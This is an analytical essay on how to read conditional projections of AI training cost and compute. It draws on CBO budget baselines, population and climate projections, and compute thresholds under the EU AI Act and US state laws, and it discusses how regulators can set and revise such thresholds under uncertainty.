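The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on the cost of legislation, projects federal spending and revenue for the next ten years on the assumption that current law generally stays in place. If a tax cut has an expiry date, the CBO assumes that it will expire. A 1985 statute sets most of the rules for this baseline, and some of them depart from current law. For example, the CBO assumes that Social Security will keep paying full benefits even after its trust fund runs out, when the law would require cuts.

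The CBO presents the baseline as a benchmark for judging new policies and says it is not a forecast of the budget. The baseline assumes that current law will stay in place, even when hardly anyone expects it to. For example, a formula adopted in 1997 required cuts in what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. Congress blocked the cuts every year from 2003 until it repealed the formula in 2015, but the CBO kept them in the baseline until the repeal.

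The baseline was still useful because Congress mainly wants to know what a bill would change. The CBO estimates this by comparing the budget with and without the bill, and many errors affect both sides. Suppose it projects revenue of $5 trillion and the true figure turns out to be $4.75 trillion, an error of $250 billion. If a bill cuts all taxes by 2%, the CBO would have estimated its cost at $100 billion when the true cost was $95 billion, an error of only $5 billion.

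However, the choice of condition can decide the result. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Congress extended most of them in July 2025 as part of a larger act. The CBO estimated that the act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law, under which those tax cuts would expire. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline in which the tax cuts continued anyway, and compared with that baseline, the act would reduce deficits by a few hundred billion dollars. The future with the act in force is the same in both calculations, and the results differ because only the first assumes that the tax cuts would have expired without it.

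The CBO also assumes that current law stays unchanged and treats the rest of its projection as a real forecast. It aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes for growth, interest rates and tax receipts. It later publishes its errors, after removing the effects of laws that Congress passed in the meantime. Separating the condition from the forecast in the same way made it possible to evaluate Scharre's cost line.

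### What "current trends" rest on

AI projections are also conditional, usually on growth continuing at its current rate. That condition depends on very different things from the "current law" assumption in budget projections, though it sounds just as neutral.

| Projection | What defines the condition | What happens if nobody makes a new decision | Published probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO budget baseline | Statutes and budget rules | Most taxes and benefits continue as written | Ranges for some results under current law |
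| United Nations population projection | Ages of people alive today and a model of births, deaths and migration | People already born grow older | For total population, since the mid-2010s |
| Climate scenario | Modellers' assumptions about policy and energy | Existing power plants and vehicles keep emitting | For warming within a scenario |
| Straight-line projection of AI training cost | A growth rate fitted to past models | Spending on larger runs stops growing | Rarely |

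The third column shows the largest difference. Social Security payments go out next year without a new vote. For AI, "current trends" of 3.5× annual growth in training cost continue only if someone decides each year to pay for a run 3.5 times as expensive as the last.

Population growth has a great deal of momentum. Keyfitz calculates that a fast-growing developing country could still grow by 70% over about fifty years even if couples immediately cut their families to 2.2 children, because so many future parents have already been born. Data centres under construction give AI some momentum too, but only for two or three years. Individual decisions also matter more in AI. No one couple's decision affects a national birth rate, but when OpenAI turned away from larger final training runs in 2025, the published record for training compute depended on xAI.

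Measurement is better in the older fields, though not everywhere. Rich countries register nearly every birth and death, but according to Keyfitz, registration was incomplete for roughly 70% of the world's people in 1984. Still, a similar uncertainty about growth matters far less for population than for training cost. If a demographer assumes annual growth of 1% and it is really 1.5%, the projection is about 5% too low after ten years. Over the same period, the two published annual growth rates for training cost, 2.4× and 3.5×, give totals that differ by a factor of more than 40.

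People's reactions to a projection matter more for AI than for population. Keyfitz saw little need to worry about self-fulfilling population forecasts, since a computer maker's plans don't change the birth rate. But AI companies' plans affect AI spending, and investors and chip suppliers read the same charts as those companies.

AI also has no equivalent of the 1985 statute. Congress can argue over which budget baseline to use, but each baseline has written rules that an outsider can apply. "Current trends" in training cost can mean growth since 2016 or since 2020, among ten models or all large ones, depending on the author. Climate science has a shared, documented set of scenarios, yet RCP8.5 still came to be treated as "business as usual". The same mistake is easier to make in AI, which has no such set.

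### Whether the label protects authors from being wrong

Some demographers have argued that "it is only a projection" excuses authors too easily. *Introduction: The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* points out that a projection is correct by definition unless its author miscalculates, and criticises demographers who "wash their hands" of how people use the results. Agencies adopted the word "projection" after their forecasts had failed, which supports this criticism. The International Energy Agency's defence of its solar scenarios excused the agency in the same way. An author can also attract attention with a large number and later disown it by calling it a projection.

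The CBO's projections are just as conditional, but Congress can still hold the agency to account. The label "projection" does harm when authors don't provide, as the CBO does, rules that others can apply and a later comparison with what happened. Stating every assumption doesn't excuse a badly chosen one. An author who projects a path without disclosing that they think it has a 2% chance has told readers less than they need, even if the arithmetic is correct.

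Defenders of leaving out probabilities reply that invented ones would mislead people more. If a researcher writes that constant growth to 2036 has a 12% chance, the figure looks like a measurement even though it is a guess. Readers may also stop preparing for an outcome that is given a low probability. Grubler and Nakicenovic wanted researchers to study the whole range of outcomes for a similar reason.

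The RCP8.5 case counts against this reply, because readers supplied their own probabilities when none was given. Those who gave the four pathways equal weight put RCP8.5 at 25%, and those who called it business as usual put it far higher. An expert guess of 10% would probably also have been too high, given the later estimate of less than 1%, but it would have misled people much less.

The fields differ in how much evidence they have for a probability and how soon it can be checked. Demographers can draw on decades of records from many countries, but they may wait 20 or 30 years to learn whether they were right. AI forecasters have a short record from a few companies, so their probabilities are mostly judgement, but their errors come to light quickly. For example, the RAND forecast of a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP will be settled within two years of the question being asked. Thin evidence is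 therefore a poor reason to give no probability for the next few years of growth.

Leaving out a probability is easier to justify for a date as distant as 2036, when Scharre's projection reaches $8 trillion for one training run. Any exact probability for a particular path that far ahead would be mostly made up. A verbal judgement, such as Scharre's remark that the trend is unsustainable, is enough to keep readers from mistaking the $8 trillion for a forecast.

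## How policymakers can use a conditional projection

Scharre's remark that the trend is unsustainable helps only those who read it. Policymakers often see a projection in a summary, a headline or a colleague's memo, which may give the number without its condition.

### How the condition gets lost

Scharre lists the assumptions on page 14 of the report and warns there that many "may turn out to be incorrect", but the executive summary, on pages 1 to 3, has no such warning. Scharre writes in the summary that training compute "could" reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that this "appears possible" within cost and hardware limits. These claims are more cautious than the straight line because they are about what is possible and rest on the tapered projection. Scharre is firmer in the conclusion, describing the "baseline trajectory" as systems "vastly more powerful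 than today" without an "if" or a "could".

Korinek (2024) writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that "if current trends continue", there may be trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade. This projection is properly conditional because it puts the condition and the number in the same sentence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes exponential growth in compute, data and algorithms until around 2030 as "technically feasible". Like Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits, it addresses how far growth could go and gives no probability that growth will continue. It also presents four OECD scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030, and describes all four as plausible without ranking them.

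*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) states the condition most weakly. It starts with the conditional phrase "At this rate", but the next sentence uses the word "foresees" for an extrapolation to AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. It then adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

Their 5,000-fold figure has also changed meaning. It extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, here with an 80% success rate. No existing measurement shows that a model that can complete tasks 5,000 times as long is 5,000 times as capable. Bengio and colleagues report the same trend in its original unit, task length, and say that if it continues, AI will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030.

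A policymaker could therefore read three projections for roughly the same date: 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, 5,000 times its task length and a million times its effective compute. The last two figures describe capability only indirectly, yet Scharre at one point refers to a system with a million times GPT-4's "performance".

### Reading one figure

A reader can recover most of what is missing by looking for six things, here applied to Korinek's trillion-dollar training run.

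| What to find | Korinek's trillion-dollar run |
|---|---|
| Condition | Current trends continue to the end of the decade |
| Quantity | Cost of one training run, either for using the hardware or for buying it |
| Starting value | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, perhaps soon over $1 billion |
| Rate and period | Spending triples every year, the average for the past 10 to 15 years |
| First ceiling | Money |
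| Likeliest feedback | AI revenue, which affects whether investors pay for the next run |

Korinek supplies the first four entries, and the reader must work out the other two. Like Scharre, Korinek derives the growth rate by dividing the growth in compute (16-fold in two years) by the improvement in chips (twofold). The result is eightfold growth in spending over two years, or nearly a tripling each year.

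Tripling every year from September 2024 to the end of 2030 multiplies cost by about 1,000. A starting cost of $1 billion would grow to about $1 trillion, but a starting cost of $300 million would grow to only about $300 billion. Korinek's figure is therefore reached only from the top of the starting range. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025 gives about $200 billion at the end of 2030.

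If "cost" instead means the price of the hardware, the estimated $10 billion for Grok 4's hardware would reach $1 trillion in autumn 2029 at the same growth rate. Korinek's arithmetic is therefore plausible for buying a cluster, but his figure is too high by a factor of about five for training cost as defined here.

The reader then has to decide how likely the condition is. Data centres already under construction support rapid growth until about 2028, so a reader might give tripling a 60% chance of lasting that long. For tripling to continue until 2030, one developer would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a single cluster, partly on the basis of revenue that doesn't exist yet. If the chance of that is then one in six, the condition has a 10% chance of holding through 2030. Epoch AI's scenarios are consistent with a low probability. Its median scenario has a $200 billion cluster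 in 2030, and only the aggressive one reaches $1 trillion.

These probabilities are judgements, but a colleague who disagrees can see which one to change. An adviser could then write, "If spending keeps tripling every year, which we think has about a 10% chance, the hardware for the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by 2030." That sentence is harder to misquote than the original because the probability comes between the condition and the number.

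### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must meet extra requirements. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute for these requirements.

These rules have applied since August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), although the EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

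President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scharre explains that the administration chose this number because it was higher than any known model had used, about five times GPT-4's compute, and not because of a known danger at that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California adopted the same threshold in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York did so in the RAISE Act.

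#### The falling cost of reaching a threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to reach as chips improve. Scharre estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $155 million in 2024 and will cost $30 million in 2029, because price-performance doubles every 2.1 years. The projection has held up well so far. Grok 4's cost works out to $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and Scharre's line gives just under $100 million for that date.

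This projection doesn't depend on whether developers keep spending more. Even if the largest runs stopped growing, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would become affordable to more companies every year, as long as chips kept improving.

Better algorithms lower the cost of a given capability much faster. Scharre estimates that matching the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028. Most such models would use far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would not cover them.

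#### How many models will pass each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They assume that the world's AI computing grows about 4.1× a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4× from a detailed forecast and 6.3× from past training runs, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They estimate how much of that computing goes to training and divide that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

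In that pattern, models in each size class used about ten times as much compute in total as models in the class ten times smaller. Each model was also about ten times as large, so every class had roughly the same number of models. Their results can therefore be approximated with a short formula:

new models above a threshold each year ≈ n × log₁₀(largest run ÷ threshold)

In one forecast, about 15 new models each year are within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run in 2026 uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1.1 powers of ten above 10²⁶, about 17 new models pass 10²⁶ FLOP that year. If the largest run then grows 4× a year, the number of new models passing 10²⁶ FLOP rises by about nine each year.

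The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released. The last column shows what would happen if the largest run stopped growing after 2026 and developers released as many models above each threshold in 2027 and 2028 as in 2026.

| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2026 | End of 2028 (90% interval) | End of 2028, no growth after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77 | 165 (103 to 306) | 141 |
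| 10²⁶ | 24 | 81 (45 to 148) | 58 |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 27 (9 to 56) | 6 |

Even with no growth at the frontier, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP more than doubles in two years, because developers keep releasing models of the same size. The number above 10²⁷ depends much more on frontier growth. A regulator who keeps a low threshold can plan for a heavier workload without knowing whether the trend will last.

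Epoch AI found the same pattern over a longer period. If investment levels off, the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP still rises from about 10 at the start of 2027 to 61 by 2030, partly because cheaper computing lets training runs keep growing. If past trends continue, the number rises from about 30 to 235.

#### How reliable the counts are

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% intervals. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the support this test provides. A better test is their forecast of 32 to 64 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models, which stops around mid-2025, has 33 above that threshold, which is compatible with the forecast. Epoch AI also found 22 models that might be above the threshold but couldn't confirm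 it.

The number of mid-sized models is a bigger source of uncertainty than the growth rate. When Kumar and Manning changed the weights on their two growth estimates, the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 ranged from 150 to 195. When they assumed that smaller models receive a larger share of compute, the median rose to 359. Their data cover only notable models, and Epoch AI has found that fewer than half of the models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP are notable.

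Some evidence suggests that counts will be lower than projected. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes 18% growth a year, but developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). However, developers also disclose less than they used to, so outsiders may be missing models.

The legal count will also differ. The EU's rules don't cover models offered only in China, for example, and may not cover video generators. But they may cover models that a company never releases, as Andrš explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), and public lists can't include those models.

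#### Moving the threshold

The EU expected its threshold to become outdated. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. These two changes can justify opposite adjustments. Cheaper hardware brings more models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the frontier. Better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover models that reach a certain level of danger. Bengio and colleagues estimate that if algorithmic progress is at the top of the current range, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030.

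Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. In their median forecast, a cutoff at one-tenth the size of that run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That makes the workload predictable, but a model that needed oversight in 2026 could fall outside the rule in 2028 even though it is no safer.

### Decisions that need a forecast

Whether a policymaker needs a forecast depends on what happens if the projected growth doesn't occur. A power plant built only for AI data centres is largely wasted if growth stops. A rule that makes developers report large training runs imposes little burden if there are few such runs, and could matter greatly if there are many.

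The difference can be expressed as a break-even probability, the chance of continued growth above which acting is better than not acting:

break-even probability = loss if growth stops ÷ (loss if growth stops + gain if growth continues)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the plant brings a net gain of $2 billion if growth continues and a loss of $3 billion if it stops. The plant breaks even on average if the probability of continued growth is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Suppose the reporting rule prevents harm worth a net $1 billion if growth continues and wastes $20 million if it stops. Its break-even probability is about 2%.

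Two advisers who put the chance of continued growth at 50% and 70% would disagree about the plant, because that decision needs a careful forecast. They would still agree about the rule, because for that they only need to know that continued growth is plausible. A straight-line projection and a check of the ceilings can show this.

The break-even probability is only as reliable as the estimate of net benefit. If regulators could act on little of what developers reported, and the net benefit of reporting were $20 million instead of $1 billion, the break-even probability would be 50%. A law that required government approval before each release would cost developers much more than reporting, so policymakers would need stronger evidence to justify it, either about growth or the danger of the models.

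Planners can also make the decision depend less on the forecast. If other customers would buy most of the plant's electricity, the loss might be $500 million instead of $3 billion, and the break-even probability would fall to 20%. Planners can also buy land and apply for permits now, and decide on construction later. These steps matter most for slow projects such as long transmission lines, which take about ten years, because nobody can usefully forecast AI's power demand in 2036.

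The same reasoning applies to staffing a regulator. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If the largest run stopped growing after 2026, the number of new models would stay at about 32 a year. The Commission therefore needs enough staff for about 32 models a year whether or not the trend continues, and only the decision to hire for another 16 depends on a forecast.

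### Choosing a rule that works on several paths

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making for choices where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test each option against many possible futures to find where it fails, then change it so that it fails less often or less badly. They aim for a policy that works acceptably in most futures, even if another policy would work better in the most likely one.

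Suppose an agency can examine 40 new models a year and has to choose a threshold for 2028. These are the rough yearly numbers implied by Kumar and Manning's medians:

| Rule covers | No growth after 2026 | AI computing grows 4.1× a year | AI computing grows 4.9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 | 48 | 59 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 17 | 34 | 42 |
| Models above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 17 | 24 |

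A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP overloads the agency on both growth paths. At 10²⁷ the workload is manageable on all three paths, but if growth stops, the agency sees only two models a year and misses 15 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. At 10²⁶ the workload is manageable if growth stops or follows the middle path, and slightly exceeds the agency's capacity on the fastest path. The agency could choose 10²⁶ and arrange in advance to hire more people if the count rises too fast. About 28 new models would pass 10²⁶ in 2027 on the fastest path and 23 on the middle path, so a count near 28 would give the agency a year's notice.

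#### Warning signs

An agency can do the same for the growth trend itself by naming indicators in advance and reviewing its rules when one crosses a set value. The values in this table are suggestions based on the growth rates and limits discussed earlier.

| Indicator | Recent pace | Sign of a slowdown | Sign of faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | Grows 2.5× a year | Below 1.5× a year | Above 5× a year |
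| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | Grows 70% a year | No growth for two quarters | Doubles within a year |
| Construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre | About two years | Three years or more | One year or less |

The limits for chip sales come from the other growth rates. A dollar of hardware buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so if the computing capacity sold grows more slowly than that, buyers are spending less. If capacity sold grows more than 5× a year, it is growing faster than the computing used in the largest training run, and developers can keep to the trend without taking a larger share of the world's chips. The upper limit for capital spending is roughly the growth that leading developers would need to keep to the trend once their share of the chips stops rising.

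Some indicators give earlier warning of a slowdown than others. Companies first commit the money, then build the site, install the chips and train a model, so capital spending can fall a year or two before training runs stop growing. A count of finished models gives no advance warning. Much of the data is public. Epoch AI, for instance, offers downloadable data on AI companies and a catalogue of more than 170 AI chips with their specifications and prices.

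Compute indicators won't capture every change that matters. Bengio and colleagues also recommend tracking how AI performs on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve, and whether models gain new kinds of ability. Korinek suggests watching research breakthroughs, new products, business adoption and financial markets for signs of AI that matches humans at all intellectual work. Financial markets are also a useful indicator for compute because they reflect what investors expect to earn, though Korinek warns that they are noisy.

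A warning sign changes the probability that a projection's condition holds, but doesn't refute the projection. In the earlier example, forecaster A gave growth of 3×, 5× and 7× a year probabilities of 35%, 50% and 15%, and put the chance of a run above 10²⁷ FLOP at 51%. Suppose capital spending now stops growing for two quarters, and the chance of this was 40% on the 3× path, 5% on the 5× path and 2% on the 7× path. Multiplying these chances by the original probabilities and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the three paths new probabilities of 83%, 15% and 2%. The chance of a run above 10²⁷ FLOP falls to about 16%.

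That is a large change from one indicator, and it depends on the 5% figure being right. If such pauses are common even when growth continues, a pause is much weaker evidence. An agency should therefore check how often each indicator would have given a false alarm in the past, and treat a crossed limit as a reason to review a rule rather than to change it automatically.

### Acting too early or too late

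Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared for serious harm.

Scharre worries more about delay and thinks waiting for concrete harm will "almost certainly" make regulation too late, because AI advances faster than governments make policy, nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and copies spread quickly. Freely available equivalents took 14 months to appear after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5. Once anyone can download a model, a government can't recall it. Scharre recommends building a regulatory framework now that would use compute to identify models for closer scrutiny and combine limits on chip access with rules for the models themselves. O'Neill and colleagues add that people tend to expect linear change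 and so underestimate exponential growth. They go much further than Scharre, calling for caps on resource use and other economic reforms.

The opposite worry is that an alarming projection will lead policymakers to write rules for systems that are never built. Bengio and colleagues warn against overreacting to technical advances that may have little practical effect. Kumar and Manning note that a fixed threshold could place heavy requirements on a growing number of developers, including some whose models pose little risk. They suggest either lightening the requirements for less risky models and giving regulators more staff, or narrowing the scope of the rules. Someone with this worry would also want evidence of danger before regulators impose any costly requirement.

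The case for acting early is strongest for reporting requirements, which cost little and produce the evidence that cautious policymakers want before they go further. Scharre expects regulators to learn from notifications what models above 10²⁶ FLOP can do and what risks they pose, which nobody knew when the Biden administration chose that threshold. A licensing system or a cap on training runs would impose large costs even if the models turned out to be harmless, so a projection of compute can't justify either one without separate evidence about risk.

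The two sides can still disagree about what should happen if lawmakers fail to act when a review is due. People who fear premature regulation will want the rule to expire, while people who fear delay will want it to stay in force. Lawmakers can choose the default using the break-even probability, which is the lowest chance of continued growth at which the rule is worth having. A reporting rule that is worth having at a 2% chance should stay in force by default, and a requirement that needs a 60% chance should expire unless lawmakers renew it.
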